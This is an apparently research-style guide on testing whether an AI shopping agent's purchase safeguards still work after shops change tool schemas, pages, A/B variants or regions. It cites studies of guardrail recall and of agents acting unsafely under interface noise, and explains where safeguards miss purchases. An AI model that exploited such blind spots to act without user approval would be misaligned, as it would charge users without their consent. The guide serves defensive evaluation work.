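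An evaluator will probably have to run schema comparisons herself. A team surveyed eight MCP products in September 2026 and could determine what six of them do when an approved tool's schema widens. None of the six asks for approval again. VS Code, for example, identifies a tool by its name, so an old approval carries over to the new schema. The team's prototype sits between the agent and the server and adds about half a millisecond to each call.

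### Contract tests

A contract test checks that a service still does what a particular program needs from it. In the consumer-driven version, the team that uses the service writes example requests and lists the parts of each reply that its program reads. The service's team runs these examples before every release, so it learns which programs a change would break.

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) gives the example of a product search service used by two applications. Neither application reads the field that shows whether an item is in stock, which the service fills through a resource-intensive call to an old system. If each application checks only the fields it reads, the service can drop the stock field or add new fields without breaking either application. Pact's *Writing Consumer tests* recommends making tests as loose as possible while ensuring they still catch incompatible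 changes.

That works for a program that sends only the calls its programmer wrote, but an agent reads the current schema and may use any field in it. An ordinary contract for Larkfield's draft call would check that the reply contains a draft number, and it would still pass after the shop added `place_at`. To protect the safeguard, the developer also has to check that the reply gives the status as a draft and mentions no charge, and that the schema contains no fields beyond those in the March record.

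Larkfield is unlikely to run her tests. Pact, a tool for writing and running contracts, is a poor fit for public APIs and for services whose own team doesn't use it, according to its documentation. She can run the tests herself on a schedule, as *Contract Test* (2011) recommends for services that another team maintains. *Contract Test* advises using a test copy of the service where possible, and the live service only when there is no other choice. The schedule should follow how often the service changes, and running the tests once a day is often sufficient. A failure should create a task for someone, but it needn't stop an unrelated software release.

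Contract tests compare replies, so they can miss what a call did. Pact's documentation gives the example of a service that passes a message to another system without checking it and returns a success code whatever the message contains. If Larkfield's API accepts a draft and its payment system determines whether the card is charged, a contract test on the API would miss the charge.

### Replaying recorded probes

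A probe is a test call whose reply the developer saves while she trusts the service and compares with later replies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, developed a procedure for MCP tools:

1. Generate calls that fit the tool's schema, including extreme values and optional fields both present and absent. Save up to 512 of them with their replies.
2. Remove the parts of each reply that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers.
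3. At each later check, pick some of the saved calls at random and send them to the current tool. Keep the choice secret, so that a dishonest server can't prepare for it.
4. Score each new reply from 0, if it matches the saved one, to 1, if it is entirely different, and average the scores.
5. Accept the tool if the average is close to the tool's normal variation. Otherwise, stop using it or refer it to a person.

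The team designed the procedure to pick out a genuine tool among impostors that copy its description. Suppose there are *n* registered tools and *k* impostors. The margin γ is the smallest amount by which a wrong tool's true average score exceeds the genuine tool's. To keep the probability of a wrong choice below δ, the number of probes *m* has to satisfy

*m* > (2/γ²) · ln(2(*n* + *k*)/δ)

The genuine tool is certain to have the lowest score if every sample average lies within γ/2 of its true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a larger error for one tool is at most 2e^(−*m*γ²/2). Adding this over all *n* + *k* tools and requiring the total to stay below δ gives the formula. With γ = 0.5, two candidate tools and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 8 × ln 80, about 35.1, so 36 probes are enough.

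A developer who checks only one service has no rival tool to compare it with. Chen and colleagues derive a threshold for that case, which leads to the same formula with one candidate and gives 30 probes. The number rises steeply as the margin shrinks. If a change affects only one reply in twenty, the margin is only 0.05 even if those replies change completely, and the developer needs 2,952 probes.

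She can manage with far fewer probes if the tool always gives the same reply to the same call, because any difference is then a reason to investigate. 59 random probes have a 95% chance of finding a change that affects one call in twenty, by the same calculation as for mixed copies of a server. Choosing probes deliberately is more efficient. For example, the new default for `submit` affects only calls that omit the field, so she can detect it with a single probe that omits the field.

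The team also measured how often real tools change. It chose popular, reputable MCP servers that needed no account, fixed their versions, and saved replies from 59 read-only tools on 16 servers. It then sent the same probes eleven times over eleven weeks. The replies of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation:

- Three tools reported new weather or air quality data.
- One tool that recommends Amazon documentation drifted gradually. Its score was 0.10 after a day and 1.00 by day 55.
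- Three tools worded their error messages differently after the team reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The versions of the servers were fixed, but the version of a library they used was not.

Pinning a server's version therefore doesn't prevent its replies from changing. But none of these seven changes looks dangerous for a safeguard, and the census excluded every tool that can buy, delete or send, so its figure of 7 in 59 can't be used as the rate of relevant changes in the retest-interval formula.

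The team sent each probe three times at the start to measure ordinary variation, which would otherwise have hidden these changes. After 24 hours, 12 tools gave replies that differed from the saved ones, but only four had moved beyond their normal variation. Faults in the test equipment explained two of the others. Too few probes can also hide a change. A fixed threshold with up to 32 probes per tool, applied to the final replies, detected only three of the seven changes. Three of the four missed changes were in tools with a single saved probe.

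In another experiment, the check missed changes that its probes did not trigger. The team replaced some of an agent's tools with altered versions that sometimes returned wrong values. Without the check, 15 of 16 tasks received at least one wrong value. With it, 9 did, and all of those wrong values came from two tools whose saved probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools worked on stored tables of numbers, and its probes queried tables that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The agent's task-success score was perfect throughout, despite the wrong values.

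This method can't detect a side effect that doesn't appear in the reply. Suppose Larkfield answers a draft call with a number and the word "accepted", whether or not it charges the card. The probes would match even after the default changed. If the new reply added an order number, the software might remove it in step 2 as something that normally varies. In the team's benchmark, this step hid every difference in 40 altered tools, 34 of which had lost a date, an ID or a similar field.

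Averaging can also hide a small difference. In a reply listing 40 records, one changed field gave a score of only 0.002. The developer should therefore separately compare the fields that report orders and charges, and check the order list after each draft probe. Draft probes change the account, so they need more care than the read-only calls in the census. Chen and colleagues used only resettable sandboxes to test tools that write data.

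### Scripted users on the live site

In synthetic monitoring, a script repeats a customer's steps on the live site and alerts someone if the result is wrong. In an example from *Synthetic Monitoring* (2017), a script logs in to a test account on an online car marketplace every five minutes, removes any saved favourites, runs a search and saves two cars. It then checks that the counter on the home page shows two. As the computing association USENIX explains, some monitors use the same browser automation tools as pre-release tests, so the developer may be able to reuse her March scripts.

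A script can monitor a safeguard by proposing a click on "Place order". The test passes if the safeguard asks for confirmation, and the script then declines the purchase. The software that carries out clicks must be set to block this one, because otherwise a failed test would place a real order.

Such a script would keep passing after Larkfield added "Buy now", because the safeguard would still stop the click on "Place order". The developer could let the agent find its own way to buy in some of the runs, so that the test covers routes she hasn't thought of. At the end, she should check the account's orders as well as the page. For jobs that run without a web page, *Synthetic Monitoring* suggests a similar check, in which the test submits a transaction and looks for the resulting database entry.

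The test may also run on a slightly different version of the site than users get. The car marketplace marked its test visits by adding text to the web address, which kept them out of its statistics but also turned off third-party scripts. If one of those scripts draws a payment button, the test won't cover the button.

Frequent runs limit the damage from changes they can detect. If a redesign at Larkfield lets through 60 unconfirmed purchases a month, as in the earlier example, a daily run that can detect the problem would find it after an average of one unconfirmed purchase, compared with about 90 for a quarterly test.

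### Comparing page structure

The developer can find "Buy now" without guessing the agent's route by comparing the pages themselves. She reduces each saved page to its title and its buttons, links and form fields, with their labels and destinations, then does the same for the current page. Prices, pictures and reviews drop out. After Larkfield's redesign, the comparison might give:

```
Product page
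+ button "Buy now" -> /orders/one-click
Basket page
- title "Basket"
+ title "Your order"
```

The new button could cause misses, and the new title could cause false alarms. An engineer who maintains ordinary scripts mostly looks for elements that have disappeared, because their absence makes the script fail. For a safeguard, new elements deserve at least as much attention, since they can give the agent another way to act.

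The comparison does not detect when the shop changes what happens after a click if the button keeps its label and destination. It also covers only the pages that the developer captures.

### Which changes each method finds

| Change | Schema comparison | Contract test | Replayed probes | Scripted user | Page comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New button or workflow | No | No | No | If it breaks the script or the agent uses the new route | Yes |
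| New endpoint | If published | No | No | If the agent uses it | No |
| Endpoint shut down | If published | Yes | Yes | If the script uses it | No |
| New optional field | If published | If the test rejects new fields | No | If the agent uses it | If it appears on the page |
| Changed default, published | Yes | If a test omits the field and the reply shows the effect | If a probe omits the field and the reply shows the effect | If the script omits the field and checks the order | No |
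| Changed default, unpublished | No | As above | As above | As above | No |
| New side effect, absent from replies | No | No | No | If the script checks for that effect | No |

For Larkfield, a daily schema and page comparison would catch most of the visible changes with little effort. Detecting a change to an unpublished default would still require the three test calls for `submit`.

Every added check also produces needless alerts. Suppose the developer runs all five methods daily at ten shops, or 1,500 checks a month, and 1% of them raise an alert without a relevant change. She gets 15 needless alerts a month. If each shop has 0.1 relevant changes a month and the checks find every change, she also gets one alert that matters. If each needless alert takes 20 minutes to review, she spends five hours a month on them, and after a few months she may well stop reading alerts closely.

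If nobody acts on an alert, the safeguard stays as it was until the next scheduled test. With quarterly tests and no monitoring, the result for each shop is outdated about 14% of the time. Daily checks that find every relevant change would cut this to about 0.2% if someone acted on every alert the same day, but only to about 7% if they ignored half of the alerts at random. *SchemaCaps* raises the same concern about its own rule, since 645 questions in 21 months could still lead users to approve updates without reading them.

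The developer can decide in advance what happens when nobody responds to an alert. If the alert concerns a new way to buy or an unexpected order, the software could suspend purchases at that shop until someone investigates. If the alert is ignored, the shop loses sales, and customers will notice and report that they can't buy. Suspending purchases after every alert would interrupt them more than once a month at the average shop, mostly for no reason, so changes to wording or read-only tools can wait for the next scheduled test.

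## Testing across A/B variants, personalised pages and regions

The developer runs all those checks from one account, in one country and usually in one browser, but Larkfield may show another customer a different page at the same moment. She may therefore have tested her rules only on the checkout that nine in ten users get. For the other users, a purchase could go through without their being asked, even if nothing has changed since March.

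### Why two visitors get different pages

In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page, called variants, to different groups of people and compares what they do. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes the usual form, which assigns users at random to one of two versions. A staged release can look the same from outside, but it is drift that has reached only some customers so far. For example, a company might give a new checkout to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone.

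Other differences depend on the visitor. The March record already covers account type and language, but the device also matters because a shop may shorten its pages for phones. Laws also vary by region. Visitors from the EU often have to answer a cookie banner before they can use a page. German law requires an order button to state that the customer will have to pay, commonly as "zahlungspflichtig bestellen". It also requires most sites that sell subscriptions to consumers to provide a cancellation button, so an agent in Germany may be able to cancel online a subscription that a customer elsewhere has to cancel by phone.

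Many differences don't affect a safeguard, and the same difference can matter for one rule and not for another.

| What some visitors get | Likely effect on the safeguard |
|---|---|
| One-click purchase | A miss, if the rules cover only the payment page |
| Translated button label | A miss, if the rule matches the English words |
| Extra confirmation step before the charge | A false alarm on the first click, and a miss if no rule covers the second |
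| Option selected in advance, such as a subscription | The agent asks, but the question may leave out the option |
| Different price | None, unless a rule sets a spending limit |
| Different order of products | None on a label rule, but the agent may pick the wrong product |

Reisman's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* describes a fitness-tracker company that tested "learn more" against "buy now" on a button for visitors from six particular IP addresses. It also describes two charities that experimented with the default amount in their donation boxes. An agent that left the default unchanged would donate a different amount depending on the variant.

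### How common simultaneous variation is

Reisman's data came from a January 2016 crawl of 100,000 popular websites. He studied the 3,306 that used Optimizely, a service for running A/B tests, and found about 51,471 experiments with an average of 2.4 variations each. The crawler visited only home pages, and some of the experiments were actually bug fixes that developers had delivered through Optimizely. Miller and Hosanagar, in *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, collected 2,732 tests that 252 online sellers ran over three years, or about 11 per company. Another older study, by Iordanou and colleagues, examined why shopping sites treat visitors differently. According to *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019), it found that location and A/B tests explained more of the differences than a visitor's earlier browsing did.

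An experiment in September 2025 measured the size of the groups. Volunteers added the same 18 to 20 groceries to their carts on Instacart, a US delivery platform, at the same time and from the same store. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five such tests with 437 participants, of whom 193 supplied usable data. Instacart showed 74% of the items at more than one price, and some at five. Most shoppers fell into groups that saw the same price for every item. One store in Saint Paul had seven groups, and the group with the highest total contained 5% of the shoppers. In Seattle, 8% got the lowest total.

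Age, race, gender and income did not explain the price differences, which fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers at random, by product category and location. Results looked the same in a test where the participants were all in one room. One shopper had the lowest prices overall but the highest for peanut butter and carrots, so an account can be in a low-price group for one product and a high-price group for another.

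Groundwork Collaborative campaigns against such pricing, but Instacart did not dispute that the tests took place. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), Instacart said that ten retailers took part and announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the tests. The study shows that a large shopping site can have variants that reach only one customer in twenty, but it covered prices and stopped before payment, so it provides no evidence about checkout buttons.

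Some differences between two visits are unrelated to experiments or the visitor. In *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues (2023) made about 1.66 million page visits with five browser setups, two of them identical and running in parallel from Germany. Between the identical browsers, elements from the website itself loaded exactly the same further content in 82% of cases, compared with 75% for elements from other companies, such as adverts. One of the identical browsers also loaded 34% more elements than a browser that pressed no keys after opening the page, partly because many pages load content only when someone scrolls.

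The developer's script should therefore scroll before it lists a page's buttons. Fetching each page twice, which already filters out noise, also helps identify variants, because a difference that persists for one account and never appears for another is probably a variant. Demir and colleagues didn't log in or start any payments, so the noise at a checkout could be higher or lower than their figures.

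### Location and time in tests of web agents

Researchers often don't report where they ran an agent evaluation. *Emergence WebVoyager* (March 2026) audited WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and compared 11 published evaluations that used it. Two ran in India, one in the United States, and eight in unknown locations. According to the audit, the sports site ESPN may show or hide whole sports depending on the visitor's location, and Amazon changes its language.

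The time of a run can also change the task. More than 75 of the original tasks named fixed dates, many of which had passed, and evaluators replaced them in different ways. A later date can make a task harder because the agent must click through more months in a calendar. *Emergence WebVoyager* sets dates relative to the day of the test, such as 20 days ahead, and replaces "open now" with a stated hour.

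OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the 535 revised tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The team also rewrote the tasks and the scoring criteria, and it did not compare the same tasks from two countries, so none of the 18-point drop can safely be attributed to location.

The team recommends running every evaluation from a US internet address. This makes agents easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether a safeguard works for users in other countries. Developers should keep the location constant within each run and repeat the run from every region where they have users.

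### The same task for ten different users

To compare users directly, Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, filled ten simulated phone apps with content to suit each of ten invented people, while keeping each app's structure the same. Six agents, all built on fairly small open models, attempted 120 tasks for each person. The target was the same for everyone in half of the tasks and came from the person's own content, such as a saved post, in the rest.

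The average success rate was 50.0%, and individual users' rates ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%. With 720 attempts per user, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly six points between the best and worst of ten users, so the nine-point gap is only modest evidence that some users are harder to serve.

The difference between screens is clearer. All six agents completed fewer of the intermediate steps on screens whose content depended on the user than on other screens, by 12 points on average. They often selected the wrong item. For example, one agent opened a post with a similar title before scrolling far enough to see the right one.

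Individual agents completed 16.7% to 25.8% of tasks for all ten users. Some of those failures may come from ordinary variation between runs, since an agent with a 90% chance of completing a task would complete it ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

The study measured task success and included no safeguards. A rule that matches a button's label would probably work equally well for all ten users, because the buttons didn't change. But the agents' mistakes affect what a confirmation has to contain. If an agent may pick the wrong project to delete, the confirmation should name the project, because a user who sees only "Delete this project?" has no chance to notice the mistake.

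### How many accounts it takes to find a variant

Suppose Larkfield shows "Buy now" to a share *p* of its customers. The number of independent sessions *n* that the developer needs for a 95% chance of seeing the button at least once follows from the same calculation as for mixed copies of a server:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of sessions with the variant | Independent sessions needed |
|---|---|
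| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 8% | 36 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For two separate variants at 5% each, she needs 72 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing both.

The sessions have to be independent, and repeated sessions from one account may not be. As *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* explains, A/B tests commonly assign variants by user, so a returning customer gets the same variant. If Larkfield assigns variants by account, 59 sessions from one account have only a 5% chance of finding a variant shown to 5% of accounts, the same as a single session. Using ten accounts raises the chance to 40%, however often she uses each one.

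The developer therefore needs to know what the shop assigns variants to. For visitors who haven't logged in, it may assign them to cookies, so clearing the cookie gives her another chance of getting a different variant. If the shop assigns variants to whole regions, even 59 accounts in London may all get the same page. The shop may also select by browser, in which case automated test browsers may never get a variant that 5% of real customers see. *The Blind Men and the Internet* (2019) raises a similar concern about researchers who visit websites from cloud computers and assume that people at home get the same pages.

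After finding a variant, the evaluator still has to measure the safeguard's recall on it. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguard misses fewer than 10% of purchases there, she needs 29 test purchases with no misses. With random sessions, she would need about 580 to get 29 on a 5% variant. Because account assignments persist, she can instead run all 29 tests from one account that has the variant.

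### Strata and the worst result

The developer can divide her tests into strata, groups of accounts with the same region, account type and device. Three regions, two account types and two devices make 12 strata. With 59 accounts in each, she would need 708 accounts, far more than she could reasonably open. She can start with the strata where her customers buy most and those where she expects the checkout to differ, such as accounts with a saved card.

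An evaluator should test the strata at the same time, as the Instacart volunteers did. If she tests Britain on Monday and Germany on Friday, a change to the site on Wednesday will look like a difference between countries.

In this invented result, each stratum has 40 accounts with one test purchase each, all through web pages.

| Stratum | Share of real purchases | Purchases caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
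| UK, desktop, saved card | 55% | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| UK, phone, saved card | 25% | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| UK, any device, no saved card | 15% | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Germany, any device | 5% | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Average, weighted by purchases | 100% | – | 85% |

The safeguard never works for German customers, because neither the button nor the page title is in English, but the 85% average suggests that it fails only occasionally. On UK phones, 16 of the 40 accounts had the "Buy now" button. The developer should report the 0% for Germany beside the 85% average, with the counts. She could also keep the agent from buying in Germany until she has translated the rules.

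Raising an agent's average success rate can leave some users no better off. When Park and colleagues trained one agent on example tasks, its average success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. Further training that rewarded success across different users raised the average to 64.5% and the share completed for all ten users to 27.5%.

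The worst of many results is also likely to be low partly by chance, especially if the strata are small. If the safeguard caught 37 of 40 purchases in one stratum, the developer should repeat the test there with new accounts before rewriting a rule. The repeat is unnecessary if the safeguard caught none of the 40.

### Recording the variant, or working without it

The March record already has the account type, region, language and button lists. For each test session, the developer should add the device, browser, type of internet connection, account history and time. For *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies* (2022), Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues visited 4.5 million pages with 24 setups and found that even slight differences between them affected the results. Researchers often leave out such details. In a survey of 117 web measurement papers, 73% did not state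 which pages they had analysed, according to *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026).

Sometimes the page identifies the variant. The Optimizely scripts that Reisman collected listed every experiment on the site, with its variations and intended audience, and set cookies to mark visitors who were in an experiment. If a shop still exposes such a list, the developer can save it and see which variants she hasn't tested.

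If the shop chooses the variant on its own servers, the page may contain no such label. She can then group sessions by their button lists and treat each distinct list as a variant. The agent's software can make the same comparison for real customers, storing the buttons but no names or addresses. If 150 customers use the agent in a month, at least one will almost certainly get a 5% variant. When the software finds a list that the developer hasn't tested, the agent should ask the customer before every click that could buy something. This will cause false alarms whenever Larkfield starts an experiment, but it protects the first customer who gets a new button.

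Two variants can also have identical pages and differ only in what a click does, so the developer has to compare the resulting orders across accounts. If 59 independently assigned accounts each make one test purchase and the safeguard catches them all, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of accounts in that stratum get a variant in which the safeguard always fails. If two accounts get different results from the same page and she can't find out why, she should record the variant as unknown and have the agent ask before any purchase in that stratum.

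Larkfield might offer to exclude her test account from its experiments. That would make her results easier to repeat, but she would be testing a page that some of her customers don't get. The exclusion is useful only if Larkfield extends it to every account the agent uses.

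## Measuring what a safeguard loses when the interface changes

If the developer repeats her test after Larkfield's redesign and recall is lower than in March, the redesign may be the cause. But she may also have picked harder cases, or the provider may have updated the model behind her safeguard. To measure the effect of the redesign alone, she has to change the interface and keep everything else the same.

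Zheng and colleagues tested safeguards on different websites, not on different versions of the same one. *TimeWarp* and several newer benchmarks compare versions of the same interface, but they test agents without a separate safeguard. None of these studies measures how much recall a safeguard loses when an interface is redesigned.

### The paired test

The experiment runs one safeguard on an old and a new version of an interface:

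1. List effects rather than clicks, such as "buy the kettle with the saved card" or "change the delivery address", and mark which of them need approval.
2. For each effect, find the action that produces it on each version. For the kettle, that might be "Place order" on the old pages and "Buy now" on the new ones. Check the shop's order list to confirm what each action does.
3. Freeze the safeguard, including its model, instructions and threshold.
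4. Run it on both versions during the same period, in random order.
5. Count the misses and the false alarms separately.

Larkfield won't restore its March pages for an October test. But if the safeguard reads only the page and the proposed click, the developer can test it on saved captures of those pages, without carrying out any clicks. If she runs an MCP server herself, she can install its old release.

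Matching actions by effect leaves out silent changes, where the same call now does something different. Once `submit` defaults to true, the old draft-saving action is matched to a call that sets `submit` to false, which the safeguard rightly allows. The developer should therefore also replay the original actions unchanged and label each by what it does now. The old draft call, which omitted `submit`, was harmless in March but now buys the basket, so it counts as a miss if the safeguard allows it.

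Some effects exist on only one version, such as a subscription that the shop has just introduced. She should report these separately, because there is no old result to compare them with. If the judge is a language model, she should also run the old pages twice. The two runs will probably disagree on a few actions, and she can attribute only disagreements beyond that number to the redesign.

### An example with invented counts

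Suppose the developer has replaced her four rules with a language model that rates each click. She tests it on 100 purchases and 400 harmless actions, each on both the old and new pages. All the counts are invented. "Right" means the safeguard stopped a purchase or allowed a harmless action.

| Actions | Right on both | Right only on old pages | Right only on new pages | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
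| 100 purchases | 77 | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 400 harmless actions | 370 | 22 | 2 | 6 |

Recall falls from 92% to 78%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 7%. Reporting only the fall in overall accuracy, from 97% to 90%, would make the loss sound mild, even though misses rise from 8 to 22.

The uncertainty depends on the pairs where the result changed. If *b* of *n* pairs are right only on the old pages and *c* only on the new ones, the loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

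√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Recall on the purchases falls by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21. If she had tested 100 purchases on the old pages and 100 unrelated ones on the new pages, the same recall figures would have given a wider interval, about 4 to 24. The false-alarm rate rises by 5 points, with an interval of about 3 to 7.

She can also work out in advance how many pairs she needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss *d* when a share *q* of the pairs changes, she needs roughly 7.8(*q* − *d*²)/*d*² pairs. If she wants to detect a loss of 5 percentage points and expects 7% of the pairs to change, she needs about 210 pairs.

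The new recall of 78% applies to the mix of routes in her list. Suppose 30 of the 100 purchases use "Buy now" on the new pages, and the safeguard catches 15 of those and 63 of the other 70. If the agent actually uses "Buy now" for 80% of its purchases, recall is only 58%. To find the actual mix, she should let the agent shop freely on a copy of the new site and count how often it takes each route.

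### What WebGuard shows about safeguards

Zheng and colleagues' WebGuard data come closest to measuring how well a safeguard works on unfamiliar pages. They trained their strongest guardrail, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 labelled actions from 115 websites. It caught 86.0% of high-risk actions on 15 rarely visited sites. Its recall was 23 percentage points lower on 39 social and entertainment sites, the domains absent from its training data, than on 35 new sites in domains the training data included.

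That gap may not show how much a thorough redesign would weaken a safeguard, because the test sets contain different actions as well as different pages, and the social and entertainment actions may be harder to judge. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which the team did not train on any of the data, also caught between 8 and 18 percentage points fewer high-risk actions on the social and entertainment sites than on the new sites in familiar domains. A paired test avoids this problem because the actions it compares have the same effects.

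A redesign could also weaken a safeguard more or less than a move to a new site would. After a redesign, Larkfield still sells kettles to the same customers and probably keeps most of its wording, so the safeguard faces fewer changes. But the redesign may change just the one control that charges the card, and an average over hundreds of actions on other sites would hardly reflect the effect of that change.

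The errors suggest which redesigns would do the most damage. The guardrails gave false alarms on the word "Checkout" and also rated intermediate steps of a US passport application as high-risk, although only the final "Submit" has legal consequences. At Larkfield, such a guardrail would give a false alarm on "Checkout" today. If the shop changed that button to charge the card immediately, the same alarm would be correct, even though the guardrail had not improved. If "Continue" charged the card instead, the guardrail would probably miss the purchase.

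WebGuard's main results include recall and overall accuracy but no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether a guardrail kept its recall on new sites by stopping more harmless clicks. The models it tested also date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 caught at most 59% of high-risk actions in any test set, but a 2026 model might do much better.

### How agents cope with changed interfaces

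*TimeWarp* tests agents on 231 goals across six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. People completed about 97% of the tasks on every version, so the changes didn't make the tasks impossible. The effect on agents depended on what they read. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, succeeded on 20.4% to 27.8% of tasks, depending on the version, when it read the page's source code, and on 2.6% to 21.4% when it read screenshots with the page's elements marked.

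Training on one version made agents more fragile. After training on the oldest version, Qwen-3 4B succeeded on 23.0% of tasks there, but its success rate fell steadily to 9.7% on the fifth version. Without this training, it succeeded on 18% to 23% of tasks on every version. After training on five versions, it succeeded on 29.7% of tasks on a sixth that it had not been trained on. Tuning a guardrail on one snapshot may make it fragile in a similar way.

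WebGuard's results weakly agree with *TimeWarp*'s on screenshots. The two guardrails that read screenshots lost 21 and 23 points of recall from new sites in familiar domains to sites in unfamiliar domains, while their text-reading counterparts lost 8 and 18. But the text model that lost only 8 points got many more labels wrong overall, so some of its recall may have come from flagging too much.

Reusable procedures also work less well when a site changes. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) let agents learn procedures on one version of GitLab, Magento or WordPress, then tested them on 355 tasks under six conditions. Some conditions used a newer version or another theme of the same site. Others changed its layout and markup, or added pop-ups that blocked clicks until the agent dealt with them. The goals and success criteria stayed the same. Across four learning methods, success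 averaged 46% on the original version, 36% on the new one, and 22% on the original with pop-ups.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with and without interface noise. The 42 kinds of noise included slow loading, promotional overlays and misleading titles. The agents ran on newer models, mostly GPT-5.5, and got three attempts at each task. All seven completed fewer tasks with noise. The best agent's completion rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the largest proportional fall among the web agents was from 31.3% to 17.9%.

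In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests of tool calls, adding one overlapping tool lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 300 tasks by 4.7 percentage points. Rewording descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points (about four tasks), and renaming or reordering fields lowered it by 0.7 points (about two tasks). In the team's two main tests, 33 of the 169 wrong calls after the changes still fitted the schema. A format check would have let these through, so only a safeguard that considers what a call does could stop them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points in a similar test, which suggests that stronger models are less sensitive to such changes.

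In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) studied faults rather than redesigns. They used a proxy between the agent and the site to delay pages, return server errors or hold back the scripts that make buttons work. They report that success dropped significantly on three existing benchmarks, with agents that mostly used GPT-4o. They expect a good agent to refresh the page and try again, as a person would. Retrying is sensible for a search, but if a shop takes an order and the confirmation page fails to load, retrying could buy the goods twice. A paired test for payments should therefore include a purchase that succeeds but appears to fail.

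### Which kinds of change hurt most

The table shows how much of their original success agents lost, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%.

| Change | Study | Relative loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or reordered fields | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 1% |
| Reworded tool descriptions | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 2% |
| Extra tool with an overlapping description | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 6% |
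| Altered layout and markup | Chen and colleagues | 11% |
| New version or theme of the site | Chen and colleagues | 23% |
| Pop-ups that block clicks | Chen and colleagues | 53% |
| Altered appearance | Wu and colleagues | 16% |
| Unexpected responses to clicks | Wu and colleagues | 23% |
| Misleading or ambiguous content | Wu and colleagues | 27% |
| Delays and interruptions | Wu and colleagues | 35% |

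The studies used different agents and tasks, so only comparisons within a study are reliable. In each study, changes to wording or appearance did the least damage, and new obstacles or distractions did more.

Interface changes would probably rank differently by their effect on safeguards than by their effect on agents. A pop-up can trap an agent for the rest of the task, but a safeguard only has to judge the next click, and closing a pop-up is usually harmless. New wording may affect a safeguard far more. If Larkfield renamed "Place order" to "Buy", most agents would find the button, but the safeguard's rule for the old label would no longer match. An extra tool or button is the change most likely to hurt both, because the agent may choose it by mistake and the safeguard may have no rule for it.

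### From an agent's losses to a safeguard's

Task success exaggerates small errors because an agent has to get every step right. If a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes 82% of tasks. If a redesign lowers its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes only 60%, so a 3-point drop in accuracy becomes a 22-point drop in task success. A safeguard checks one action at a time, so its recall might fall by much less than an agent's success. But an agent can often retry a failed step, whereas a safeguard can't stop a payment it has already let through.

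The harm to users depends on both:

unconfirmed purchases = purchases the agent attempts × miss rate

Suppose the agent gets 1,000 shopping tasks a month, and the safeguard has the invented miss rates from the paired example, 8% on the old pages and 22% on the new ones.

| Situation | Purchases attempted | Miss rate | Unconfirmed purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 800 | 8% | 64 |
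| After it, if the agent often gets stuck | 200 | 22% | 44 |
| After it, if the agent copes well | 780 | 22% | 172 |

If the agent gets stuck often enough, unconfirmed purchases fall even though the safeguard is worse. With these miss rates, that happens only when attempts fall below 291, a drop of about 64%. A redesign that the agent handles well is therefore more dangerous than one that confuses it, as long as a confused agent does nothing else harmful.

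*RealGUINoise* gives reason to doubt that condition. Wu and colleagues listed the unsafe actions and consequences for each task and had GPT-5.5 check the record of every run. In a pilot study, its safety verdicts agreed with people's 97% of the time. Agents that failed more often also did more harm. The phone agent AppAgent completed 40.0% of its tasks without noise and 8.6% with it, and the share of its runs that were safe fell from 100% to 54.3%. That share fell from 100% to 80.0% for another phone agent, and from 98.6% to 78.6% for Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

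These results probably overstate the danger of an ordinary redesign. Some of the noise was deceptive, such as fake search bars, so some of the unsafe behaviour may have come from agents falling for tricks that an honest shop wouldn't use. AppAgent also had only 35 tasks. Still, a confused agent may click things that a successful one never would, so the list of harmful actions in a paired test should include some away from the normal route, such as accepting a subscription offer or deleting a saved address.

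Agents that completed a task both with and without noise also took different routes in the two runs. Turning one run into the other took edits equal to 81% of the original run's length, on average. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but a safeguard tested only on the original route would have to judge many actions that were not in the test.

Developers can also improve an agent's performance without changing its safeguard. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a layer that checks the format of each tool call and returns invalid calls to the model for correction. On 200 tasks with changed tools, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%, with no further training. The layer does not check whether the user would want the call. In the Larkfield example, a repair like this could move the agent from the second row to the third while the safeguard still misses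 22% of purchases.

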